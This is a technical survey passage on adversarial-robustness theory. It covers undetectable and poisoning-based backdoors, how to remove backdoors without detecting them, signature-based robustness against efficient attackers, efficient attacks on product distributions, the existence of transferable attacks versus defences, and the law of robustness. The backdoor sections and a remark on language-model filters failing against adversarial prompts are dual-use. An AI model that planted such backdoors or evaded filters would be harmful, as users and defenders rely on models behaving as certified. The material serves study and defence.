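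In this result, the user rather than the learner faces the computationally hard problem. In the tasks of Bubeck and colleagues, every efficient learner fails, even an honest one. A backdoor requires a dishonest trainer, but the query-only construction works for any task.

Testing also cannot always establish that a model is robust. A backdoored model can be indistinguishable from a robust one even though every input to the backdoored model has an adversarial example. Any efficient test that accepts the robust model must then accept the backdoored one almost as often. Users can avoid this problem by accepting only models whose robustness they can verify, for instance through a proven bound on the Lipschitz constant, but they must then reject robust models that lack such a proof.

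An attacker who controls less of the training has less power. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can convey the secret rule for triggering the backdoor only through the labels of training examples. The training procedure has to learn the rule from those examples, and a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it by running the same procedure. The attacker therefore cannot plant a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn. The defender still has to obtain examples that trigger the backdoor, which may be difficult. Kaneko's theorem does not cover trainers who set the parameters directly or tamper with the random numbers.

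### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues showed in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) that a user can sometimes remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. They compared this to washing your hands, which removes germs even if you can't see them.

The method comes from work in the 1980s on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100 but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To find 37 + 85, we can pick a random number such as 58 and use the program to compute 37 + 58 = 95, 85 − 58 = 27 and 95 + 27 = 22. All three answers are right about 61% of the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely, even if the program always gets 37 + 85 wrong.

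For machine learning, Goldwasser and colleagues assume that the true labels follow a simple known pattern. If the pattern is linear, the user picks two random points on a straight line through the input, asks the model for its predictions at both, and extrapolates from them to estimate the label at the input. The user repeats this several times and takes the median estimate. Each point on its own is distributed like ordinary data, where the model is usually accurate, so the attacker cannot make most of the estimates wrong.

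Randomized smoothing, a common defence that averages the model's answers near the input, lacks this protection because a dishonest trainer can corrupt all the answers near a chosen input.

The linear method needs no labelled data, and its number of queries does not depend on the dimension n. But the random points usually lie far from the input, so extending the line magnifies errors by a factor of about 20n. For inputs of 3,072 numbers, a prediction accurate to 0.1 requires a model accurate to about 0.0000016 at most points. A refined version reduces this magnification if the noise in the true labels is harmless. For polynomial patterns, the factor is much larger and grows roughly as n raised to the polynomial's degree.

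A different method produces an entire clean model when a few strong patterns determine the labels, as in shallow decision trees. For some of these tasks, this method runs in polynomial time, while the known methods for learning from scratch take superpolynomial time.

All these guarantees require inputs that are spread uniformly over a known region and labels that nearly follow the assumed pattern. Photographs meet neither condition. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work for real models.

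## Can limits on the attacker's computation protect a classifier?

A robust classifier must withstand every change within the perturbation radius, including changes that nobody could find. In practice, a classifier would be safe enough if its adversarial examples took too much computation to find. Cryptography relies on this kind of safety. When a short key encrypts a much longer message, an attacker with unlimited time can break the encryption by trying every key, but no real attacker has that much time.

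To be protected by limits on the attacker's computation, a defender needs a classifier for which every efficient attack fails on nearly every input. The NP-hardness of finding adversarial examples doesn't guarantee this, because it concerns only the worst case. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) constructed the first task with provable protection of this kind.

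### A security game

Cryptographers usually define security through a game between a challenger and an attacker. Garg and colleagues define robustness in the same way:

1. The challenger trains a classifier h on random examples, then draws a new test input x with label y.
2. The attacker receives x and y. It may also run h on any inputs it likes and draw more examples.
3. The attacker outputs an input x′ that differs from x in at most b bits, and wins if h gives x′ a label other than y.

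The classifier may also refuse to answer, which marks the input as tampered with. The attacker doesn't win if h refuses an altered input. But a refusal counts as an error if the attacker leaves x unchanged, so a classifier can't appear robust by refusing everything.

A classifier is computationally robust with risk R if every efficient attacker wins the game with probability at most R plus an amount that shrinks faster than the inverse of any polynomial as the inputs grow. When training and sampling are efficient, the challenger is efficient too, so anyone who claims to have broken the classifier can prove it by playing the game.

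### Signing every input

A digital signature scheme has a secret signing key, which produces a short signature for any message, and a public verification key, which lets anyone check a signature. An efficient attacker who has seen valid signatures on some messages cannot produce one for a new message. Signature schemes exist if one-way functions do, although the very short signatures in this construction require one-way functions that take exponential time to invert.

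The construction starts with any classification task and a classifier that is accurate but vulnerable. For example, the classifier might misclassify 5% of unaltered inputs, but 60% once an attacker has changed the 10 most damaging bits. For each input x, the program that generates the data creates a new signing key and verification key, and signs x. It encodes the verification key with an error-correcting code, attaches the encoded key and the signature to x, and discards the signing key. The new classifier decodes the verification key and checks the signature. If the signature is valid, it returns the old classifier's answer for x. Otherwise, it refuses to answer.

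For example, let the signature have 512 bits and the encoded key 8,000 bits, with a code that can repair any 1,000 changes. An efficient attacker who may change 1,000 bits can try three things:

- **Changing x.** The attacker then needs a valid signature for the new x, which is exactly what the signature scheme prevents.
- **Changing only the signature.** Even if the attacker finds another valid signature for x, the old classifier still receives the same x and gives the same answer.
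- **Substituting a new verification key** whose signing key the attacker knows. The decoder repairs the changes and recovers the original key.

An efficient attacker therefore wins barely more than 5% of the time. An attacker with unlimited time can change the 10 most damaging bits of x and then try all of the roughly 10¹⁵⁴ possible signatures until one passes. This attack changes at most 522 bits and wins 60% of the time.

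A single pair of keys for the whole task would be simpler, but the learner would then need the verification key as well as the examples, and nobody without the signing key could generate new data. Using fresh keys for each example solves both problems, but the attacker can then try to replace a key, so the construction needs the error-correcting code.

Changing a single bit of x makes the classifier in this construction refuse to answer, which is a practical weakness. Garg and colleagues note that some systems, such as one that reads traffic signs in real time, always have to give an answer. They built a second task for these systems, in which each input carries many copies of a string. The string is a valid signature in class 1 and an invalid one in class 0, and the classifier answers 1 if any copy is valid. An attacker has to spoil every copy to turn a 1 into a 0. A single forged copy is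 enough to turn a 0 into a 1, but only an attacker with unlimited time can produce it.

In this second task, the gap between the two kinds of attacker depends on the choice of classifier. A majority vote among the copies would withstand even unlimited attackers, because they would have to change half of the copies. Garg and colleagues obtained a gap that persists for every efficient learner by applying the first construction to the tasks of Bubeck, Degwekar and their colleagues, where robust learning is computationally hard. Every classifier that an efficient learner can produce for the signed task is vulnerable to unlimited attackers, but a signature-checking classifier withstands all efficient attackers. The underlying classifier that it uses only has to be accurate on unaltered inputs, which is easy to achieve in those tasks. So even when a learner cannot find a classifier that withstands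 unlimited attackers, it may be able to build one that is safe in practice.

### Any such gap requires hard problems

Garg and colleagues also proved a converse. Suppose that an efficient program can generate the data and check distances, and that efficient attackers succeed noticeably less often against some efficient learner than attackers with unlimited computation do. Then an efficient program can generate logic puzzles that almost always have a solution, but that no efficient algorithm can solve with more than negligible probability.

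The proof turns the game into logic puzzles. The generator draws h, x and y as the challenger would, then writes a puzzle whose unknowns are the bits of x′. To solve the puzzle, x′ must lie within the radius and h must label it wrongly, so any solution is a successful attack. In the example above, about 60% of these puzzles have a solution, but an efficient algorithm solves at most about 5%.

The generator then bundles 1,000 puzzles, and solving the bundle requires solving at least 325 of them. About 600 of the puzzles have solutions, so the bundle is almost certainly solvable. An efficient algorithm solves at most about 50 on average, so it has at most about a 15% chance of reaching 325. Requiring solutions to many bundles at once makes that chance negligible.

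This conclusion is stronger than P ≠ NP, which guarantees that hard puzzles exist but not that anyone can generate them. It is weaker than the existence of one-way functions, which would let the generator produce each puzzle together with its solution. Garg and colleagues left open whether a gap in robustness also implies one-way functions.

### Efficient attacks when coordinates are independent

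For some data, limiting the attacker's computation gives almost no protection. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, studied product distributions, in which each coordinate of an input is drawn independently. They measured changes by Hamming distance, the number of coordinates that differ, so an attacker may change a coordinate by any amount. The attacker wins if the classifier's label for the altered input differs from that input's true label.

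Concentration of measure already implied that a misclassified input usually exists nearby. Suppose an input is 10,000 coin flips and the classifier is wrong whenever at least 5,100 are heads, which happens about 2.3% of the time. A typical input has about 5,000 heads, so changing 100 tails to heads is enough to cause an error. But an attacker who doesn't know the rule and turns over 100 coins at random typically changes the number of heads by only about 10.

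Mahloujifar and Mahmoody showed how to find a nearby error efficiently for any classifier. The attacker goes through the coordinates in order and keeps an estimate of p, the probability that the classifier will be wrong if the remaining coordinates are random. It estimates p by filling in the rest of the input at random many times and checking the answers. At each coordinate it follows these rules, where τ is a small threshold of order 1/√n for n coordinates:

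- If some value would raise p by at least τ, use that value.
- If the existing value would lower p by at least τ, replace it with one that doesn't lower p.
- Otherwise, leave the coordinate alone.

At the end, p is either 0 or 1, because no randomness remains. The coordinates that the attacker leaves alone move p up and down by small amounts that mostly cancel out, so they are unlikely to push it to 0. Each change raises p by about τ more than leaving the coordinate alone would, and since p cannot exceed 1, the attacker needs only about 1/τ changes.

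If the classifier starts with an error rate μ, the attack raises it to ρ with an average number of changes of at most

(2/μ) · √(n · ln(2/(1 − ρ))).

With a million coordinates and an initial error of 10%, changing about 46,000 coordinates, or 4.6% of them, is enough to raise the error to 99%. But the bound becomes useless when the classifier is accurate enough. With 150,000 coordinates and an initial error of 1%, it allows more changes than there are coordinates.

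*Computational Concentration of Measure* (Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) fixed this by measuring changes in p as ratios. If p is 0.5%, the original attack may ignore a coordinate that lowers it to zero, because the drop is smaller than τ. Measured as a ratio, that drop is very large, so the new attack prevents it. If the attacker knows p exactly, the average number of changes is at most √(2n · ln(1/μ)). For 150,000 coordinates and a 1% error, that is about 1,200 changes, or 0.8% of the coordinates. The full algorithm, which has to estimate p, matches the best possible bound up to a constant factor.

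Etesami and colleagues also proved that simpler attacks can fail. Attackers who can only query the classifier may need exponentially many queries if they choose them all in advance, or if they query only inputs within the distance from the original allowed for the final adversarial example. The coordinate-by-coordinate attack avoids this problem because most of its random completions are far from the original input.

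These results don't contradict the signature construction, because signed inputs don't have independent coordinates. The signature depends on x and the key, so changing x makes the signature invalid. When coordinates are independent, no part of an input carries information about any other part, so the classifier can't use one part to check whether another was changed.

### Could photographs or text carry a signature?

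Photographs fall between these two cases. Their pixels are far from independent, so the efficient attacks above are not guaranteed to work on them, and Etesami and colleagues say they do not rule out robust classifiers for images or speech. But photographs would be protected in the way signed inputs are only if changing the content required a matching change elsewhere that is easy to check and infeasible to compute. Nobody has found such a relationship among the pixels of ordinary photographs.

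Garg and colleagues are more hopeful, but leave the question open for natural tasks. They argue that an attacker has exponentially many changes to search through, and that some trained networks seem to resist known attacks better than anyone can prove. They suggest looking for proofs of robustness against efficient attackers only, which might guarantee more than existing proofs do. Marro and Lombardi found that standard attacks produced adversarial examples almost as close to the original input as the nearest possible ones. This is evidence against a large gap between efficient and unlimited attackers, at least for small networks.

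Engineers could also add real signatures, for example by building a signing key into a camera. This would protect a photograph from changes between the camera and the classifier. It would not help against someone who puts a sticker on a traffic sign before the camera photographs it. Ordinary resizing or compression would also invalidate the signature.

When the input is text, the attacker is often its legitimate author. A signature can prove who wrote a prompt or document and that nobody has altered it since, but not that it is harmless.

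### One attack for all defenders, or one defence for all attackers

So far, the attacker has had to stay close to a given input. The October 2026 revision of *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* drops the perturbation radius and lets the attacker submit any input. In return, the defender may flag suspicious inputs as well as answer them. A party's size is the number of elementary operations in its program, which is roughly its running time.

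A **transferable attack** is a single procedure for generating inputs that succeeds against every defender up to a given size. To succeed, the inputs must make each defender answer wrongly with substantial probability, and the defender must flag them only about as often as it flags natural inputs. Either condition is easy to meet alone, since nonsense inputs can cause errors and natural inputs already meet the second condition.

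In an **adversarial defence**, the defender publishes an accurate model and a rule for flagging inputs, but keeps some of the rule's random choices secret. Attackers up to a given size may study everything the defender has published. For every such attacker, either the model must answer the attacker's inputs mostly correctly, or the rule must flag them at a noticeably different rate from natural inputs.

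A task with no transferable attack does not necessarily have an adversarial defence, because each attack may fail against a different defender. The theorem shows that a learnable classification task has one or the other if the successful side can use quadratically more computation than its opponents. Specifically, if a learner of size somewhat below √S can learn the task, then either a transferable attack or an adversarial defence of size about S succeeds against all opponents of size up to about √S.

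Głuch and colleagues had proved an earlier version with a third possibility, a watermark that lets a model's trainer prove ownership of it. With a quadratic gap, the third possibility is unnecessary.

### The proof as a zero-sum game

The proof uses a huge table with a row for every attacker and a column for every defender of size about √S. Each entry is the defender's score, which is the probability of a correct answer plus a measure of how well the defender distinguishes the attacker's inputs from natural ones. The defender tries to maximize this score, and the attacker tries to minimize it.

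John von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that this game has a value if both sides may choose their strategies at random. The attacker has a random mixture of programs that keeps the score at or below this value against every defender, and the defender has a mixture that keeps it at or above this value against every attacker.

Richard Lipton and Neal Young later showed that a mixture of only about √S programs is nearly as good. The quadratic gap arises because each program has size about √S, so the whole mixture has size about √S · √S = S, ignoring logarithmic factors.

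If the value is low, the attacker's mixture is a transferable attack, because it keeps both parts of the score low against every small defender. If the value is high, the defender has a strong mixture B and builds the defence from it. The defender publishes an ordinary learned model f, keeps B's random choices secret, and tosses a secret coin to choose between two flagging rules. One rule flags an input if B would flag it, and the other if B and f label it differently.

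If B can distinguish the attacker's inputs from natural ones, the first rule can too. Otherwise, B must answer most of the attacker's inputs correctly, so B and f usually disagree when f is wrong on one of them. B and f rarely disagree on natural inputs, so the second rule detects an attacker who often fools f. Seeing f doesn't help the attacker, because the learner is small enough that an attacker in the game could run it and produce such a model itself.

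The proof shows that either the attack or the defence exists but gives no practical way to find it, since the table has a row for every possible program of size √S. Its guarantees are also modest. For a learner with a 1% error, the attack makes every small defender wrong at least 10% of the time, with flag rates within one percentage point of those for natural inputs. The defence either keeps its error under attack below 25% or flags attacks at a rate at least 0.005 percentage points different from its rate for natural inputs. Noticing a difference that small could take up to about 100 million inputs, so the defence may detect that an attack is taking place without identifying the inputs responsible.

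### A task for each side

Public-key encryption gives a simple classification task with a transferable attack. Each natural input contains a public key, a bit y and an encryption of y. Its label is y, so a learner can classify it by reading the unencrypted bit. The attacker encrypts a random bit and puts another random bit, chosen independently, in the unencrypted position. The true label is the encrypted bit, so a defender without the secret key can do no better than guess, and can't tell that the attacker chose the two bits independently.

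The same idea works for any classification task. The construction attaches an encryption of 0 to every natural input and defines the label so that an encryption of 1 reverses it. The attacker then attaches an encrypted random bit. Adding cryptography to the data can therefore make any task impossible to defend against efficient attackers, but it can also protect any classifier from them, as the signatures of Garg and colleagues do. Researchers have also shown that every efficient filter for language models can fail to distinguish adversarial prompts from harmless ones.

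A threshold task can be defended even against an attacker with unlimited time. Its inputs are whole numbers, and the label is 1 for every number from some unknown threshold upwards. Suppose the largest training example with label 0 is 412 and the smallest with label 1 is 420. The model can be wrong only on the numbers from 413 to 419, so the defender flags those, and the attacker cannot cause an error anywhere else. With enough training examples, natural inputs rarely fall in this gap. Głuch and colleagues proved more generally that tasks with bounded VC dimension have defences against attackers with unlimited time, so a transferable attack is possible only for more complex tasks.

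### When computing after the input arrives helps

The proof fails for generative tasks, where an input can have many valid answers. Two models can disagree while both are right, so their disagreement no longer shows that one of them is wrong. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* also constructs a generative task that has neither a transferable attack nor an adversarial defence when the gap in computation is just below quadratic. The construction relies on several cryptographic assumptions.

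The task is built on a long computation whose steps must be done one after another, so extra hardware hardly speeds it up. An input at level ℓ contains the state of this computation after ℓ steps and a short proof that the state is correct. A valid answer is a correct state at least √ℓ steps further on, with its own proof. For an input at level 10,000, the answer must be at level 10,100 or higher. Natural inputs nearly always have low levels, and half of them are encrypted, which hides the level.

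Suppose a defender uses 10¹² steps for training and publishes a model that answers in far fewer than 10⁶ steps. An attacker can feed the model's answers back as new inputs. Each valid answer advances the computation, so about two million calls bring it to level 10¹². Around that point the model must fail, because its training did not reach much further and it cannot do the remaining steps quickly enough. The attacker then tests the model on encrypted inputs for which the attacker holds the decryption key, to make sure that it fails on encrypted inputs too. Finally, the attacker submits an encrypted version of the input on which the model failed. Neither the model nor the flagging rule can distinguish this from an encrypted natural input.

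A defender who computes after receiving the input succeeds where every published model with the same training budget fails. This **active defence** continues the computation from the state that the attacker supplied, working directly on the encrypted data if necessary. An attacker with about 10¹² steps cannot produce a valid input far beyond level 10¹², so about 10⁶ further steps are always enough. The defence also rules out a transferable attack, because its answering stage works without the trained model and is itself a small defender that no attack of size 10¹² can fool.

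A second task gives the same result for data instead of time. Each level is the number of different signatures someone has collected from examples. The active defence draws some new examples after the input arrives.

The active defence's advantage depends on limiting how long the published model may take to answer. A model allowed 10⁶ steps per answer could do what the active defence does. The theorem therefore shows that extra training cannot always replace computation when answering. It is less direct evidence about language models that reason for longer before they answer, because the active defence runs a separate, provably correct computation and doesn't use the trained model. Whether any task requires a defender to combine the trained model with a separate computation is an open question.

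For classification, an active defence cannot have this kind of advantage, because the defender can run it inside a secret flagging rule and compare its answers with those of a published model, as in the proof of the dichotomy. It is unknown whether every classification task has an attack or a defence when the gap is smaller than quadratic, and whether every generative task has one when the gap is quadratic or larger.

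## What is the law of robustness, and why does it hold?

The law of robustness concerns how many parameters a classifier needs, regardless of how long it takes to find a robust one, which is the subject of the hardness results. The law addresses an old puzzle about why neural networks are so large.

### More parameters than examples

A straight line has two parameters, its slope and its height, and those are enough to pass through two points. More generally, solving n equations takes about n unknowns, so a model with about n parameters should be able to fit n examples, however many numbers describe each one. *The Cost of Robustness* (Kim, Moon and Yun, 2025) cites a proof that ReLU networks can fit any n distinct examples with even fewer parameters, about √n, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 60,000 examples, that is about 245 parameters, each of which must store about 245 bits if the labels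 are coin flips.

Engineers build much larger networks than this. In Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Prove Why Bigger Neural Networks Do Better* (2022), computer scientist Alex Dimakis says that networks now routinely have more parameters than training examples, which is known as overparameterization. Sébastien Bubeck recalls in the same article that he and his colleagues noticed a connection with network size while studying adversarial examples. A model with n parameters may be able to fit n examples, but only with a function that changes very sharply.

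### The conjecture for two-layer networks

In 2020, Bubeck, Yuanzhi Li and Dheeraj Nagaraj stated this idea precisely for two-layer networks, whose output is a weighted sum of m hidden units. They considered n random points on the unit sphere in d dimensions, each labeled −1 or +1 with equal probability. They conjectured that any two-layer network that fits these labels has a Lipschitz constant of at least order √(n/m).

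Each hidden unit has about d parameters, so a network with n/d units has about n parameters. For 60,000 examples in 784 dimensions, n/d is about 77, and the conjectured lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is about 28. Reducing the bound to about 1 would take 60,000 units, one for each example.

Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj proved some cases of the conjecture, including when n is about as large as d. Shmalo (2026) has since proved it for ReLU networks, up to a logarithmic factor, in *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights*.

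### The general law

Bubeck and Sellke proved a law that covers almost any kind of model with p parameters, including deep networks. Suppose the model's mean squared error on the training data is at most σ² − ε, where σ² is the noise level. Then, with high probability over the random choice of training data, its Lipschitz constant L satisfies

L ≥ (ε/σ) · √(nd/p),

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. A two-layer network has about m·d parameters, so √(nd/p) becomes √(n/m), as in the conjecture. The bound holds for every setting of the parameters at once, so no training method can avoid it.

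The noise level σ² is the average of Var(y | x), the variance that remains in the label y once the input x is known. Suppose the true class is −1 or +1, and an annotator reverses 10% of the labels at random. For an input whose true class is +1, the average label is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the variance is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. The variance is the same for the other class, so σ² = 0.36. A model that outputs the average label for each input has a mean squared error of 0.36. To get below 0.36 on the training data, a model has to fit some of the annotator's random mistakes.

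The law also assumes isoperimetry, which means that every smooth function is nearly constant on most of the space. A distribution satisfies c-isoperimetry if, for every bounded function f with Lipschitz constant L and every t ≥ 0,

P( |f(x) − average of f| ≥ t ) ≤ 2·exp(−d·t² / (2cL²)).

The constant c is of order 1 for Gaussian data with variance 1/d in each coordinate, for a sphere of radius 1 and for a hypercube of diameter 1. On the unit sphere in 784 dimensions, for example, the first coordinate is a function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 and values from −1 to 1. Its typical size is only about 0.036, though, because the squares of the 784 coordinates add up to 1. With c = 1, the formula implies that any function with L = 1 differs from its average by 0.2 or more on at most three inputs in ten million.

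This is concentration of measure, the phenomenon used earlier to prove that almost every input can lie close to an error. Here it limits what a smooth function can memorize.

### Why a smooth function rarely fits random labels

The proof is simplest when the labels are coin flips and the model has to fit them exactly. Suppose we choose a function f before drawing the data. To fit every example, f must equal +1 on the inputs labelled +1 and −1 on those labelled −1. These two values are 2 apart, so at least one is at least 1 away from f's average. Isoperimetry makes f very unlikely to take that value.

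Suppose the unlikely value is +1, with d = 784, L = 5 and c = 1. The probability that f equals +1 on a random input is at most

2·exp(−784 / (2 · 25)) = 2·exp(−15.68),

or about three in ten million. About half of the labels are +1. With 60,000 independent examples, f has to reach the unlikely value about 30,000 times, which has a probability of at most about 10^(−195,000). In general, the probability that f fits all the labels is about exp(−nd/L²), ignoring constants.

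The factor d comes from isoperimetry, and the factor n from the independence of the examples. If L is 28, the square root of 784, the isoperimetry bound for one example exceeds 1 and so rules nothing out. A function that steep can vary enough to match random labels.

### Counting the functions a model can represent

A model represents many functions, and training can pick whichever one fits best. The union bound handles this choice. It says that the probability that at least one of N events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. For N functions with Lipschitz constants of at most L, the probability that any of them fits the data is therefore at most about

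N · exp(−nd/L²) = exp(log N − nd/L²).

This is tiny unless log N is at least about nd/L². In the example with L = 5, the model would need around 10^195,000 different functions to have a realistic chance of fitting the labels.

A model with continuously adjustable parameters represents infinitely many functions, but small changes to the parameters produce almost the same function. Bubeck and Sellke therefore select a finite set of parameter settings such that every function in the model is within ε/8 of one from the set. If the parameters lie in a region of diameter W, and the function changes at a rate of at most J as the parameters move, they need at most

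(1 + 60·W·J/ε)^p

settings. The logarithm of this number is p times a factor that grows slowly with W and J. Setting log N to about p gives p ≥ nd/L², or L ≥ √(nd/p).

This step requires limits on the size of the parameters. If they could be arbitrarily large, the count could be infinite and the argument would fail. If W and J grow only polynomially with n, d and p, the extra factor is moderate. For W·J = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.5, it is about 19, which lowers the bound on L by a factor of about 4.3.

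The same counting argument applies to compressed networks. If at most s of the p parameters are nonzero, the logarithm of the number of settings is about s·log p, so the law holds with s in place of p, up to a logarithmic factor. Bubeck and Sellke conclude that distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a large one, does not avoid the law. The small network can gain at most a factor logarithmic in the large network's size.

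### When the labels are only partly random

Real labels are mostly predictable, and training rarely fits them perfectly. For this case, Bubeck and Sellke split each label into a predictable part g(x), the average label for that input, and a noise part z = y − g(x). The mean squared error of f is then

average of z² + 2 · average of z·(g(x) − f(x)) + average of (g(x) − f(x))².

The first average is close to σ². The average of z·g(x) is close to zero, because the noise has mean zero for any given input. The last term cannot be negative. The error can therefore fall to σ² − ε only if f correlates with the noise, with the average of z·f(x) at least about ε/2, or ε/4 after allowing for random fluctuations.

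A smooth function correlates poorly with the noise. By isoperimetry, its values differ from their average by only about L/√d. The average contributes almost nothing to the correlation, because the noise averages to nearly zero over the examples. The deviations contribute n independent products of typical size σL/√d, whose average is typically about σL/√(nd). For coin-flip labels with L = 1, n = 60,000 and d = 784, this is about 0.00015.

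The correlation reaches ε only if it is about ε√(nd)/(σL) times its typical size, which has a probability of about exp(−ε²nd/(σ²L²)). A model with p parameters can represent about exp(p) distinguishable functions, so one of them is likely to reach ε only if p is at least about ε²nd/(σ²L²). Solving for L gives the law of robustness, which is that L must be at least about (ε/σ)√(nd/p).

The noise assumption enters through z. If every label were perfectly predictable, a small, smooth model might fit them all by representing g, and the argument would give no minimum size. Bubeck and Sellke first published a version of the bound with ε in place of ε/σ, and that version is weaker when σ is less than 1.

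### A worked example

The MNIST collection of handwritten digits has n = 60,000 training examples in d = 784 dimensions. Suppose a dataset of the same size has inputs that are random points on a sphere of radius 1 and labels that are coin flips, and the model fits the labels exactly. Then ε and σ are both 1, and the bound is √(nd/p), where nd is about 47 million.

The last column of the table gives the best robustness that L could guarantee if the sign of the output decides the class. The output at each training input is +1 or −1, so its sign cannot change within a distance of 1/L of that input.

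| Parameters p | L is at least about | Guaranteed radius is at most about |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 28 | 0.04 |
| 100,000 | 22 | 0.05 |
| 1 million | 6.9 | 0.15 |
| 10 million | 2.2 | 0.46 |
| 47 million | 1 | 1 |

With 100,000 parameters, the model has more parameters than examples, but L can guarantee robustness only to changes of about 5% of an input's length. The bound on L falls to 1 only at about 47 million parameters, or 784 per example. By then it adds nothing new, because fitting opposite labels at two random points on the sphere, which are typically about 1.41 apart, already requires L to be at least 2/1.41, or about 1.41.

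The bound is lower when the labels are less noisy or the model fits them less closely. If an annotator reverses 10% of the labels, σ is 0.6. An exact fit then has ε = 0.36, which multiplies every bound in the table by 0.36/0.6 = 0.6, so at 100,000 parameters L must be at least about 13. If training stops at an error of 0.18, half the noise level, the bound is about 6.5.

These figures ignore constants and logarithms, which make a large difference. One version of the theorem has an explicit constant of 10,000 under the square root, which would reduce the bound of 22 to 0.22. The direct calculation for L = 5 loses less to constants, but it also gives a lower number than the formula. If each parameter can take 1,000 different values, a model needs about 65,000 parameters to represent 10^195,000 functions, whereas the formula gives nd/25, or about 1.9 million. The formula is therefore a reliable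 guide to how the bound scales with n, d and p, but not to its exact value. Photographs of digits are also not random points on a sphere, and they vary in far fewer than 784 independent directions.

### A smooth function with n(d + 1) parameters

A lower bound could be far below what models really need. Bubeck and Sellke showed that theirs is nearly tight by writing down a smooth function that fits the data with about nd parameters. It places a bump at each training input:

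f(x) = y₁·g(‖x − x₁‖) + … + yₙ·g(‖x − xₙ‖).

Here g(0) = 1, and g falls smoothly to zero as the distance grows to 1. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are almost certainly all more than 1 apart if their number grows only polynomially with d. Each training input therefore lies outside every bump but its own, and f returns exactly the right label.

With a slightly narrower bump, where g falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 over a distance of ½, no two bumps overlap and the Lipschitz constant L is 2. Specifying the function takes d numbers for each input and one for its label, for a total of n(d + 1) parameters, or 47.1 million in the example. Under the law, a Lipschitz constant of order 1 requires about nd = 47.0 million parameters.

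Smaller models can use the same construction, but with a larger L. They first project every input onto a subspace of p/n dimensions, chosen independently of the data. Each example then takes only about p/n parameters, but the projection also brings the inputs closer together, so the bumps have to be narrower. With p = 6 million, the subspace has 100 dimensions. Distances shrink by a factor of about √(784/100) = 2.8, and L grows by the same factor, matching √(nd/p). This works as long as the subspace has at least about log n dimensions.

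The bump function is a smooth lookup table. A new random point on the sphere is about 1.41 from every training input, so the function returns 0 there and cannot classify it. But the construction proves that no argument about size alone could raise the bound by more than constants and logarithms. Shmalo gives a similar result for actual neural networks, showing that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n hidden units can fit well-separated data with a Lipschitz constant of order 1.

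Kim and colleagues use a different setting to measure how many parameters robustness requires. Their networks must give the right label everywhere within a certain radius of each training input, for any set of n examples. They express the radius as a fraction of half the smallest distance between differently labelled inputs, and don't limit how large each parameter can be. When this fraction is below about one in eight million, for n = 60,000 and d = 784, robustness needs no more parameters than an ordinary fit. At a fraction of one half, the number needed in the worst case is somewhere between about 150,000 and about 2.3 billion, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

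### Deep networks

In a deep network, a small change to an early layer can grow as it passes through later ones. The rate J at which the output responds to the parameters can therefore grow exponentially with the number of layers, D. The proof depends on the logarithm of J, so depth adds only a factor of about D to the count, and the law becomes

L ≥ √(nd/(D·p)),

for a fit well below the noise level. With 50 layers, this bound is about 7 times lower than for a shallow model with the same number of parameters. Taken literally, the formula suggests that engineers should make networks deeper instead of wider.

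Bubeck and Sellke give a second bound that makes this advice doubtful. Let B be the product, over all layers, of the most that each layer's weights can stretch an input, counting any layer that stretches by less than 1 as 1. If the network's nonlinear functions, like ReLU, never magnify differences, L can be no larger than B. The law then becomes

L ≥ √(nd/(p·log B)).

If each of 50 layers stretches its input by a factor of at most 1.1, B is about 117 and log B is about 4.8, so depth weakens the bound by a factor of only 2.2. For the first bound to be tight at large depth, a network would need a B exponentially larger than its actual Lipschitz constant, and Bubeck and Sellke knew of no such example.

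In the law of robustness, a weight that a network uses in several places counts as one parameter. This matters for convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image. The law depends on their parameter count, even though they can perform far more arithmetic than that number suggests.

### The law as a generalization bound

The law can also be read as a statement about generalization, which means that a model's error on new data is close to its error on the training data. This reading uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in a class can match random signs. Suppose we draw n inputs, assign each a sign of +1 or −1 by coin toss, and find the function whose values correlate best with the signs. The Rademacher complexity is the average of that best correlation over many repetitions.

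Under isoperimetry, a model with p parameters and a Lipschitz constant of at most L has a Rademacher complexity of at most about the larger of

1/√n and L·√(p/(nd)).

A standard theorem bounds the gap between the training error and the error on new data by a quantity of the same order. No model can have an expected error below σ² on new data, because the noise there is unpredictable, so a model with training error σ² − ε has a gap of at least ε. For any fixed noise level, small or large, L·√(p/(nd)) must therefore be at least of order ε, which is the law without the improvement for small σ.

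This bound also explains how an overparameterized model can generalize. Suppose a model has 470,000 parameters, nearly eight for each of the 60,000 examples, and a Lipschitz constant of 1. The usual bound based on counting functions is about √(p/n) = 2.8, which is useless for errors between 0 and 1. With smoothness and isoperimetry, the bound is about 0.1. Without isoperimetry, the law also loses its factor of d. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) proves only L ≥ √(n/p) for arbitrary bounded data.

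The generalization bound works for many measures of error, but it requires a function with a meaningful Lipschitz constant. A classifier's scores may not have one, because dividing every score by 100 also divides L by 100 without changing any label. The original law avoids this problem by requiring the outputs to fit the labels numerically. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) replaces L with the average distance from an input to the nearest input that gets a different label. It proves that, in high dimensions, a classifier needs about nd parameters to keep this average distance large if its training error is well below the best error achievable on new data. The result also covers classifiers whose scores jump, such as networks with rounded weights and activations.

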